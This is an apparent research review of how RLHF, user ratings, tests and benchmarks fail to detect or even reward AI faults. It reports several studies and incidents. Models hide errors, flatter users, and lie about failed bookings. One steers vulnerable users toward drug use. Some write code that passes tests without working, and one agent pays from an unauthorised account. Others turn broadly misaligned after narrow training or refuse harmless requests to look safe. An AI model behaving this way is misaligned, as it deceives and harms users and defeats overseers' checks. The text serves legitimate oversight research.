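RLHF favors hiding errors. This incentive disappears if the rater is at least five-sixths sure that silence means a hidden failure, but that suspicion can also make RLHF favor a worse action. Suppose CUDA installs only 10% of the time and the rater is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure. Stopping without attempting the installation is best, with a true return of 1, but the rater values it at −4.4. Trying openly has a true return of −2.5, which the rater estimates correctly. RLHF therefore favors attempting an installation that will probably fail, because the attempt shows the rater that the model is not hiding anything.

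In a second example, the model installs Python and may then install NumPy, a numerical package. By default, NumPy's installer logs only errors, so if the log shows none, the model may have installed NumPy or never tried. With a verbose option, the log shows a successful install but fills with text that the rater dislikes.

Lang and colleagues trained models on both tasks with simulated raters. They also tried a "belief-aware" version of RLHF, which is given **B** and treats each choice as a judgement of what the rater believed had happened.

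| Task and chance of success | Rater's belief about a silent log | Standard RLHF | Type of failure | Belief-aware RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% hidden failure | Hides errors | Deceptive inflation | Hides errors |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% hidden failure | Tries openly | Overjustification | Stops (best) |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% quiet success | Never tries NumPy | Both | Installs quietly (best) |
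| NumPy, 50% | 10% quiet success | Uses verbose option | Overjustification | Installs quietly (best) |

### What unlimited feedback cannot settle

In the first row, an AI given belief-aware training still hides errors, because a successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not errors were suppressed. The rater's choices therefore reveal only the average value of success with suppression and success without it.

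Suppose the rater thinks the two kinds are equally likely. Both are really worth 11. If the kind with suppression were instead worth 21 and the kind without it were worth 1, the average would still be 11, and the rater would make every choice with the same probability as before. But the best policy would change, because hiding errors would then be worth 8 on average and installing openly would be worth −1.5. A learning algorithm cannot determine which set of values is right from the rater's comparisons, however many it receives.

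A change *G*′ in the returns is invisible in this way if **B***G*′ = 0, meaning that *G*′ is in the kernel of **B**, written ker **B**. *G*′ must also be a change that could come from adding up rewards for individual states. The matrix **Γ** does this adding, so *G*′ must belong to its image, im **Γ**. Lang and colleagues call the overlap, ker **B** ∩ im **Γ**, the ambiguity. They prove that even unlimited choices and perfect knowledge of **B** determine *G* only up to the addition of a constant and a member of the ambiguity. The constant does not affect the best policy.

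The same ambiguity exists in the second row of the table, where the paper attributes the good result to luck. The NumPy task has no such ambiguity, even though the rater cannot distinguish a quiet success from stopping, because other comparisons reveal the rewards of the states that make up stopping. A learning algorithm can then subtract the value of stopping from the value of the silent log to find the value of a quiet success. An observer similarly infers a cart's velocity from its position, using known relations between what it can and cannot measure. When the ambiguity is zero, small errors in the assumed **B** cause only small errors in the inferred returns.

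The ambiguity resembles the unobservable subspace of a linear plant, since both consist of changes that leave every reading the same. But the unobservable subspace leaves the plant's state uncertain, whereas the ambiguity leaves the rater's goal uncertain, and with it where the controller should steer the plant. A developer who records every command the model runs knows whether it suppressed errors, but still can't tell from these ratings how much the rater would mind. To find out, the developer has to show raters the commands or ask them directly.

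Nobody could write down **B** for a real task, because it would require a probability for every possible history. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) instead describes beliefs about features, such as whether a proof is correct. The ambiguity disappears if the rater's beliefs vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur. If raters always believed that a confident answer was also correct, for example, their feedback could not separate the value of confidence from the value of correctness. Lang and Forré also prove that a developer can replace the true belief model with a broader one, provided the broader model can represent everything the true one can and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building such models from large neural networks, but have not tested this.

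### Do the qualities have to compete?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result depends on limited resources. A system that wastes resources can improve every attribute at once, so the attributes compete only after it has eliminated the waste.

Even then, effort on one quality may weaken another, leave it unchanged or support it. A language model with a strict word limit has to trade caveats against examples, so rewarding examples probably reduces the number of caveats. Training it to format dates correctly should have little effect on its chemistry. Careful reasoning may improve both the final answer, which a test measures, and the coherence of the explanation, which the test does not measure. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, *C*₁₂ is positive in the first case, zero in the second and negative in the third.

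Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this economic theory to AI and reach a gloomier conclusion. They assume that a model has a fixed amount of effort and that the evaluation covers only some of the qualities people value. The model behaves as if it gave weight λ to the evaluation and 1 − λ to what people want. They prove that the model never puts more than the ideal amount of effort into an unmeasured quality, and usually puts in less.

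Suppose two qualities matter equally, each equals the square root of the effort spent on it, and λ is 0.5. If the evaluation rewards only one of them, at its true value, the model spends 80 of its 100 units of effort on that one and 20 on the other. Total quality is 13.4, compared with 14.1 for an even split. The loss is small because the model still gives some weight to what people want. As λ approaches 1, the unmeasured quality gets almost no effort.

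The theorem compares the model's allocation with an ideal one, not with its allocation before training. If training raised the budget from 100 to 400 units, the unmeasured quality would get 80 units, up from 50 under an even split of the old budget. So the quality can improve even while the model underinvests in it. Wang and Huang also accept that an unmeasured quality can benefit from effort on a related measured one. This reduces the distortion but eliminates it only if the two qualities are perfectly related.

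They expect the problem to grow as agents get more tools, because pairs of tools can interact in ways that need separate checks. If each tool adds one quality to check, and half of all pairs interact and add one more each, 10 tools create about 33 qualities and 100 tools create about 2,575. A developer who can run three checks per tool covers about 92% of the qualities with 10 tools and 12% with 100. This calculation counts every interaction equally, though many may matter little or fail in ways that other checks would reveal.

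Wang and Huang argue, less convincingly, that one overall score controls only one dimension of quality, however sophisticated the evaluator is. But ln *a* + ln *b* is also a single number, and a model that maximised it would choose the even split. For training, every important quality needs to affect the score by the right amount.

### How hard can a developer push on a proxy?

The damage also depends on the kind of errors in the proxy. Suppose a score is the sum of an answer's real quality and an independent error, both following bell curves of the same width. On average, half of any gain in the score is then real, even among the very highest scores. If instead one answer in a thousand gets a huge bonus by mistake, the top thousandth of scores consists almost entirely of those answers, and choosing from it gives answers of average quality. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes how strong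 optimisation first becomes useless and then harmful as errors become more extreme relative to real quality.

A proxy can fail badly even when it leaves nothing out. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers an agent that can reach a valuable goal through an intermediate state that is useful only as a means. Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 1,000 and is followed by a wait of about 100 steps, so pursuing it averages roughly 10 per step. If the proxy mistakenly gives 50 per step for the intermediate state, a twentieth of the goal's reward, the agent maximizes its proxy reward by staying there and never reaching the goal.

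Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information about people's values a fixed objective needs for a highly capable agent to pursue it safely. Their lower bound is the information needed to identify a safe outcome multiplied by the number of alternatives needed in case that outcome is unattainable. They argue that this total would be impractically large, because describing one outcome could take terabytes and the agent might need millions or billions of alternatives.

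The size of the bound depends heavily on how rare safe outcomes are. In the paper's simplest model, suppose that 1% of outcomes are safe, the designer wants a safe result at least half the time, and each outcome has a one-in-a-billion chance of being attainable. The bound is then about 2.3 billion bits, or 290 megabytes, which a developer could easily supply. The basic theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. The paper relaxes this assumption by grouping outcomes of equal value and argues that the problem remains, but it leaves more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work.

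Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, Goldilocks' Law. Under mild conditions, there is some proxy that contains very little information but that an agent can still optimise weakly to improve on the starting point. In the table of clarity and accuracy, a developer who starts at 20 units of clarity and stops anywhere between 20 and 80 likewise gets a better answer than at the start.

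Developers can limit optimisation by penalising a model for moving too far from its behaviour before training. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) prove that this can prevent reward hacking when the proxy correlates with the true reward in the situations the original model encounters. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also guarantees that the policy that maximises a proxy repaired with human feedback does no worse than a reference policy on the true reward. Such guarantees apply only to the overall reward, so a model could still become less accurate if it gained enough in clarity.

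## What have real training and deployment loops failed to notice?

In theory, training can damage a quality that its score leaves out. Something similar happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

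### How the GPT-4o update passed its checks

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days, blamed the company's focus on short-term feedback from users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave more detail on 2 May. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each answer with several reward signals, such as whether it is correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with other changes. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

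Before the release, OpenAI ran several checks on the new version. One was an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their reactions with those of people using the old one.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, on prepared datasets | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Did not stop the release |
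| A/B test | Thumbs up and down, side-by-side preferences, patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |
| Expert testers | Their own impressions from using the model | Some found its behaviour slightly off |
| Sycophancy evaluation | – | Not part of the release process |

The last row describes the missing sensor. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. But their work did not affect release decisions, much as the thermometer on the wall did not affect the timed heater.

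The A/B test had a subtler fault. OpenAI judged the update using the same kind of data it had partly trained it on, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If users tend to reward agreeable answers, as OpenAI thinks they sometimes do, training makes the model more agreeable and the A/B test records the change as an improvement. Even if the people in the test were new, they had the same bias, so the test was a much weaker check on the training than it appeared to be.

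The expert testers were a working sensor that OpenAI overruled. None of them explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh these impressions against good results from every other check, and it released the update because the users who had tried it liked it. It later called this "the wrong call". The decision is easier to criticise in hindsight. OpenAI does not say how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well, and if they had doubts before every release, those doubts would be of little use as a warning, even if they were sometimes right.

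OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. It watched early use and feedback over the following two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

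Somebody had to notice the problem, but restoring the old version did not require a sycophancy score, because the rollback reversed everything the update had changed in the model, measured or not. The rollback could not remove any sycophancy that the old version already had.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before its release. The sycophancy evaluations add the missing sensor. The other changes matter more for the next unexpected problem, because they make it harder to overrule a warning about a fault that has no dedicated test.

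### Ratings from a vulnerable minority

Five months before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied the effects of training a model on this kind of rating. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated their conversations with it. In each round, the researchers trained the model towards the highest-rated conversations and away from the lowest-rated ones. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

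In one task, a user asked the model to make a booking, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users gave poor ratings when the model admitted the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to make the user doubt that the trip was a good idea. The incentive is the same as in the CUDA example, where hiding a failed installation improved the rater's opinion of the work.

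In another task, users talked about problems such as drug use, as they might with a therapist. Williams and colleagues set up the task so that only 2% of these users gave good ratings to a model that encouraged the harmful habit. The model learned to recognise those users from hints about their character and encouraged their habit, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity did not reveal this. The model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored no differently from the original model. The researchers think this is because general test questions do not contain the cues that trigger the behaviour. Somebody reading the model's real conversations could also miss it, because a random sample of 100 would include about two with vulnerable users, and there is a 13% chance that it would include none.

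Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They first mixed ordinary safety data into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations, but it improved the benchmark scores. A developer who relied on those scores would have concluded that the remedy was working.

The other remedy was to have a second language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced the harm. But in the booking task, the trained model stopped lying about bookings and learned instead to steer users away from making them, which is harder to detect. When the researchers used the second model to look for harm after training, it recognised open encouragement of drug use but again often missed subtler manipulation.

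The faulty sensor here was the rating, since some users' ratings rewarded harm, and the benchmarks did not cover the situations where the harm occurred. The experiments show that this can happen, but not how often it does. The researchers wrote the instructions that made simulated users reward bad advice, and they describe some of the feedback as unrealistic. OpenAI's experience is evidence that ratings from real users can push a model in a similar direction, although its update also included other changes and the resulting behaviour was less extreme.

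In November 2025, Anthropic reported a related result for a model that had learned to cheat during reinforcement learning of the kind the company uses for its products. The model's misbehaviour had spread beyond cheating. Chat-style safety training improved its behaviour in chat-like tests, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. As with Williams and colleagues' benchmarks, the tests resembled the safety training more than the situations in which the misbehaviour appeared, so a developer who used only the chat-like tests would have had no sensor for the remaining misbehaviour.

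### Answers that persuade without being right

Paid evaluators can also reward the wrong thing, because they don't have time to check everything. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) compared three measures of an answer: whether it was correct, whether a person with a few minutes to check it approved it, and the automatic score the model received in training.

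The researchers trained the model on two tasks. In the first, it answered a question about a long story and argued for its answer. The score came from one of two reward models, one trained on people's general preferences between chatbots and the other on people's judgements for this task. In the second, it wrote a program, which scored 1 if it passed the two simplest of the benchmark's tests and 0 otherwise. The researchers chose this rule because their evaluators typically wrote only two or three simple tests of their own.

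The evaluators had three minutes for each story question and ten minutes for each program. The table shows how often they approved answers before and after training, and how often they accepted wrong answers.

| Task and training score | Change in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
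| Story questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. After training, the model invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers, and its programs became harder to read. In one example, the program written after training passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the one written before, yet it passed every test that the evaluator wrote.

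These results need a large qualification. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, originally planned to build on the work. When they reran the training for the story questions, they noticed that the trained model gave the same letter, always A or always B, about 98% of the time. They then found two problems in the code:

- The reward model never saw the story. It received only the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, so it could judge how plausible the argument sounded but could not check it.
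- The model in training saw only the first 482 tokens of a story that averaged about 5,000. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of these shortened stories did not contain enough information to answer the question.

Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full story, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and asked the model to reason before answering. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, where guessing would give 50%. When they kept the newer model but withheld part of the story again, accuracy stayed close to 50%, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen as the reward rose. So the missing text explains why the model could not learn to answer correctly, but the older model or the lack of a request to reason must explain part of the original decline.

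In their reply in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique, Wen and colleagues point out that popular training software often shortens texts, and that they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people without time to read long documents. They still consider the misleading behaviour unintended. The comparison with busy people is reasonable, but they mentioned neither restriction in the original paper and presented their setup as standard practice. A company that discovered the same problems in its own training would probably fix them.

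The critique by Chandna and colleagues covers only part of the evidence, since they reran one of the three setups and did not repeat the study with human evaluators. The programming result is the most robust of the three. About 30% of the programming problems were cut short, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. They also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

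For the story questions, the reward model could not measure the quantity that mattered because it did not have the story. Restoring the story made that measurement possible, and training then improved the measured quantity. A check by Wen and colleagues supports this explanation. When they trained the model on correctness, it became more accurate, and its wrong answers misled people far less often. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how often ordinary RLHF makes models misleading, but they are good evidence that an approval score is a poor substitute for measuring correctness when the rater cannot check the answer.

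### Code that passes its tests

A program's tests are a more objective sensor than a human rater. A coding agent can run them, read the errors and revise the code until they all pass. But a software project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, also care whether the code is readable, follows the project's conventions and leaves other features working.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has measured this gap twice. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of issues, plus or minus 19 points. METR then reviewed some of the agent's work by hand for problems the tests did not cover, such as missing documentation, poor formatting and code that was hard to maintain. It concluded that test scores overestimated the agent's abilities. The study covered 18 tasks and one model, and METR's own staff did the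 reviewing.

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark built from past problems in open-source projects, and it counts a solution as correct if it passes a set of tests. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of these projects reviewed 296 solutions by five AI models. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each solution.

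The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written solutions that the projects had accepted years earlier. They approved only 68% of these, so their judgement is a noisy sensor too. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's approval rate by 68%, so an approval rate of 34% would become a score of 50%. The models scored about 35 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the tests before this adjustment, and about 24 points lower after it.

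Some rejections concerned only style, but the maintainers also rejected solutions that passed the tests without fixing the reported problem, and some that fixed it but broke other code. Claude Opus 4 passed the maintainers' review only slightly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but fewer of its solutions failed the tests and more failed on code quality. A developer who looked only at test results would have seen a larger improvement than the maintainers did.

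Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that programmers often write tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works equally well. This seems uncommon in the part of SWE-bench Verified that METR studied. When maintainers reviewed solutions that failed the tests, they found valid ones for only 1 of 27 issues.

The tests in METR's study were mostly accurate about what they covered, but no sensor measured the maintainers' other requirements. METR does not conclude that the agents could not meet them. Each agent submitted its work once and never saw a maintainer's comments, whereas human programmers usually revise their code after a review. Better instructions or a round of comments might close much of the gap. METR also notes that models newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most recent in the study, might get different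 results.

For the same reason, the study does not show what happens when an agent keeps revising until the tests pass. Repeated revision could improve the code in ways the tests do not measure, or produce code that does little more than pass the tests.

### Agents that refine their own output

*Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents* (Pan, 2026) examines repeated revision in experiments that Pan and colleagues first published in 2024. They found that an agent can improve a measured result while making something else worse, even though its weights never change. They call this in-context reward hacking because it happens while the model is in use, through the text in its context.

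In the first experiment, GPT-4 wrote tweets about 100 news stories in the style of four news organisations. In each round it tried to write a more engaging tweet than the last. GPT-3.5 judged which was more engaging, and the winner became the starting point for the next round. A separate classifier scored the tweets for toxicity, but GPT-4 never received those scores.

Over 11 rounds, engagement and toxicity both rose. A plain announcement that Liz Truss was stepping down as British prime minister became a tweet that began "From Leading Lady to Lamented Loser!" Average toxicity scores stayed at around 0.1 or less on a scale from 0 to 1, so most of the tweets were probably sensational rather than abusive. The experiment had no real readers, and a tweet that GPT-3.5 rates as engaging may not engage people.

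However, the direction of the change was consistent. A second toxicity classifier gave similar results. When Pan and colleagues repeated the experiment with three sizes of Claude 3, the larger models produced tweets that were both more engaging and more toxic. Toxicity still rose when the researchers told GPT-4 to avoid it, but by less. The instruction gave the agent a second goal, but the winner of each round was still chosen on engagement alone.

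The second experiment used 144 simulated tasks in which agents worked with tools such as a payment service. The researchers made some of the tools return errors. In one case, an agent tried to send somebody $332 and received an error because the account did not have enough money. After another attempt failed, it found a second account belonging to the user and paid from that without asking. The loop measured whether the payment had gone through, through the error message, but not whether the user had agreed to the new source of funds.

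Constraint violations like this one tended to become more severe as the number of errors rose from zero to three, for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Pan also reports that the agents' helpfulness increased with more errors, but this is weaker evidence. Helpfulness was measured as a running total that cannot fall, so the increase shows that the agents could still complete tasks after an error, but not that errors made them more helpful.

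In both experiments the agent's own sensor worked, but nothing inside the loop measured the harmful side effect. The researchers found it because they had added a separate measure of toxicity or rule-breaking. They also had to run the loop for several rounds before the increase in toxicity became statistically detectable, so a test of single answers would have missed it. Pan recommends testing agents over more rounds and with more unexpected errors.

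The models in these experiments are old, and later ones may be better at staying within unstated limits. But Pan thinks the problem has since reached real products, citing xAI's chatbot Grok and OpenAI's coding agent Codex as systems where feedback loops led to misaligned behaviour.

### Failures that nobody has found

People discovered each of these failures because they had a second way of measuring the result. OpenAI had the reactions of a much larger group of users, Wen and colleagues had answers that people had checked without a time limit, and METR had the judgments of maintainers. Other researchers found the errors in Wen and colleagues' own experiment only when they looked at how often the model answered A or B.

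Known cases are a poor guide to how often feedback loops miss a fault. Researchers designed several of the experiments to produce the problem, so it probably occurred more often in them than it does in ordinary use. But faults that no second sensor detects are missing from the record. Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release, partly because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

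The GPT-4o update was relatively easy to catch because a great many people saw its flattery within days. A fault affecting only 2% of users, like the one in Williams and colleagues' experiment, could have reached 10 million of ChatGPT's weekly users at the time while the other 490 million noticed nothing wrong.

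## Does correction spread to behaviour that was not measured?

A fault that no sensor detects may still disappear when a developer trains away a related one. Many behaviours of a neural network depend on the same weights, so training that corrects a measured behaviour usually also changes unmeasured ones. These changes can be helpful or harmful. The best evidence that they can help comes from Chen and colleagues, who had AI agents try to fix faults in small language models.

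### Ten faults and ten hidden tests

The study covered ten faults, including deception, sycophancy, hallucination and reward hacking. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried training methods to raise scores on three to five benchmarks, which tested the fault in different ways, and compared results on a shared leaderboard. For jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get around a model's safeguards, one benchmark added a string of text to harmful requests, another used role play and a third reworded the requests. A method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero overall.

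Some of the hidden benchmarks were further from the feedback benchmarks than others. The hidden test for power seeking used new games from the same collection of text adventures. For prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model has to process, the hidden test moved the attack to a model that was using tools.

For all ten faults, the method with the best feedback score also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. If each result were a coin toss, this would happen about once in a thousand attempts. The improvements also carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Feedback can therefore improve behaviour it does not measure. However, each hidden benchmark tested the same fault as the feedback benchmarks, so the improvement spread to new examples of the same fault, which is a narrower form of generalisation than spreading to a different fault.

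For two of the faults, Chen and colleagues ran Petri, the automated audit, on methods from different parts of the leaderboard. Petri rated the worst behaviour in each conversation from 1 (safest) to 10.

| Method's rank by feedback score | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom 1% | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Bottom 10% | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Best | 5.7 | 2.1 |

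Every trained model in the table improved on all of its feedback benchmarks, if only slightly. Yet the lowest-ranked method for deception made the model significantly more deceptive in the audit than before training. Above the middle of the ranking, better feedback scores brought little or no further improvement in the audit. Four methods per fault are too few to tell whether models this small had reached their limit by then or the benchmarks had stopped tracking what the audit measures.

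### The price of a better safety score

The ten winning methods also had the side effect of making the models worse at following instructions. Chen and colleagues tested each model on 200 prompts with instructions that a program could check, and all ten models scored lower than before training. Five of them dropped by between 9.5 and 12 points.

The study accepted these methods because each drop was within the margin of error. With 200 prompts, the check could reliably reject only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points, much as a thermostat might not respond to an error below a certain size. A single 10-point drop could be noise, but ten drops out of ten are hard to explain that way, even though the runs shared the same prompts and some of the same models.

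A model can also look safer by refusing to help. In another experiment, twelve agents spent a week training a model with 32 billion parameters on ten kinds of safety problem at once, using Petri's ratings as feedback. A score of 20 meant that the model had moved about a fifth of the way to perfect on all ten. The highest score was 48.0, but the researchers rejected that model because a separate check found that it refused harmless requests more often than the original model. The best model that passed every check scored 21.6.

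Of the 73 models that the researchers rejected, 69 failed this refusal check. Trade-offs among the ten safety problems were common but small. Willingness to help with harmful requests got worse in 135 of the 340 models, while 116 models improved on all ten problems. The larger side effect was increased refusal, which was not one of the ten. Without the refusal check, the model that scored 48.0 would have appeared to be the best by a wide margin. Chen and colleagues had added the check in advance because they knew that refusing more is the easiest way for a model to look safe. They had also anticipated, and checked for, models that produced babble, which counts as harmless in an audit, and models that recognised the audit.

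### Why several benchmarks work better than one

To find out whether the variety of benchmarks mattered, Chen and colleagues gave one team of agents a single prompt-injection benchmark. They then tested the team's best method on three others. The table shows how much the method closed the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score.

| Benchmark | Used as feedback? | Share of the gap closed |
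|---|---|---|
| Open Prompt Injection | Yes | 70.9% |
| Tensor Trust, extraction | No | −11.9% |
| Tensor Trust, hijacking | No | 2.0% |
| InjecAgent | No | 69.4% |

The last row shows that the method did almost as well on InjecAgent as on the benchmark it was trained for, so Chen and colleagues' conclusion that it learned something specific to one benchmark is too simple. A developer who had checked only InjecAgent, the hidden test in the main study, would have thought that the method worked everywhere.

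The results for jailbreaks were worse. Three teams each worked on a different benchmark, and the typical agent closed between 24% and 79% of the gap on its team's benchmark. On tests the teams had not seen, the winning methods changed the average score by less than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

One of the three benchmarks also rewarded excessive refusal. On that benchmark, methods that failed the refusal check closed 95% of the gap, compared with 43% for those that passed. The share of harmless requests that a model answered fell as low as 6%, although the researchers required at least 58%.

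A simplified model shows why variety helps. Suppose that each benchmark pushes the weights in two directions at once. A push of length 1 reduces the fault itself, and a push of length 2, at right angles to it, improves the score only on that benchmark. If the second push points in an unrelated direction for each benchmark, averaging *n* benchmarks shrinks it to 2/√*n* but leaves the first push at 1. A training step of length 1 then moves the model towards repairing the fault by

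1 / √(1 + 4/*n*).

The value is 0.45 for one benchmark, 0.71 for four and 0.89 for sixteen. Averaging does not remove a flaw that every benchmark shares, such as a good score for refusing.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Harmful behaviour can spread much further than the repairs did in Chen and colleagues' main study. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley et al. trained GPT-4o to write code with security flaws and not tell the user about them. The trained model also gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and argued that AI should enslave humans, although none of the training examples contained any of this.

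In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained the model on 6,000 coding tasks. It then gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected, all unrelated to security, compared with 0% before training. On a broader set of 48 questions, the rate was 6%. The newer GPT-4.1 reached about 50% on the selected questions. Other researchers got similar results by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports.

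Training on secure code did not cause the effect. In the original tests, training on the same insecure code also did not cause it when the user had asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a security class. The insecure code was identical in both cases, so the difference must lie in what it implied about the assistant that wrote it.

The effect also occurs when a model receives only scores and has no examples to copy. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded bad answers on a single subject, and the model became misaligned on other subjects too. A feedback loop that rewards the wrong thing in one area can therefore cause harm in areas it does not measure.

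### One character behind many behaviours

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into many features, some of which correspond to recognisable concepts. They compared the features before and after training the model on bad answers.

One feature that grew stronger was normally active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona". Adding this feature to the original model's activations made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave better. These interventions are stronger evidence than a correlation would be that the feature affects behaviour.

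Their explanation is that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. An ill-intentioned character is more likely to write insecure code without a warning, so training on such code strengthens that character. The character also gives bad medical advice and wants power, so the training strengthens those traits too.

Two later studies support this account in other models. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a small set of directions in the activations of a 14-billion-parameter model before any harmful training. Removing them throughout the harmful training cut the misalignment rate from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the original model raised its rate to as much as 45.4%. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) raised and lowered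 misalignment in four open-weight models by changing single features.

The explanation may be incomplete. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful training also weakens a model's ability to keep different characters apart. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) treats why the effects are so broad as an open question, and points out that a single misalignment rate does not show which behaviours have changed.

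### How complete is the reversal?

Narrow training can make a model broadly worse, but it might also make one broadly better. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code. Its misalignment rate fell to 0.1%. Training it instead on a similar amount of correct but unrelated health advice reduced the rate to 0.5%.

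This spillover was useful, but the health advice did not repair everything. The model given it still wrote insecure code more often than the model trained on secure code. On a wider range of tests, all the misbehaviours became less common, but some remained more common than they were originally.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested whether misalignment remains after such repairs. They further trained misaligned models on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. Standard tests then showed almost no misalignment. When the researchers asked for answers in a format resembling the original coding tasks, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about ten times as often, though still only 0.41% of the time.

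Far more misalignment remained when the researchers mixed the good and bad examples instead of training on the good ones afterwards. With 20% insecure code in the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard test but 22% of the time with the coding format. GPT-4.1 gave them 31% of the time with the coding format. Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 on the insecure code for teaching, which had seemed harmless in the original tests, and it gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the questions mentioned a class.

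A model can recover completely on the measured behaviour while much of the damage remains. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a model that gave misaligned answers 40.7% of the time after training on risky financial advice. The researchers used two versions of a method that changes the model's activations to make it more honest.

| Model | Honesty score | Misaligned answers |
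|---|---|---|
| Before harmful training | 56.3% | 0% |
| After harmful training | 46.2% | 40.7% |
| Steered towards honesty, first version | 79.4% | 24.2% |
| Steered towards honesty, second version | 74.6% | 20.8% |

Both versions made the model more honest than it was originally, but more than half of the misaligned answers remained. A developer who measured only honesty would have thought the model was fully repaired.

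### Can anyone predict the direction?

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied seven forms of consistency training to models they had deliberately given faults. This training, which people often assume is harmless, teaches a model to give similar answers to different versions of a question, usually with the model's own answers as the examples.

One form of consistency training reduced reward hacking by 55 percentage points and emergent misalignment by 17, but increased sycophancy by 19. Africa and Mani suggest that whether the training reduces or increases a fault depends on how stable the fault is. Reward hacking took many different forms, so training for consistency tended to remove it. The sycophantic answers all followed much the same pattern of validation and praise, which the training reinforced.

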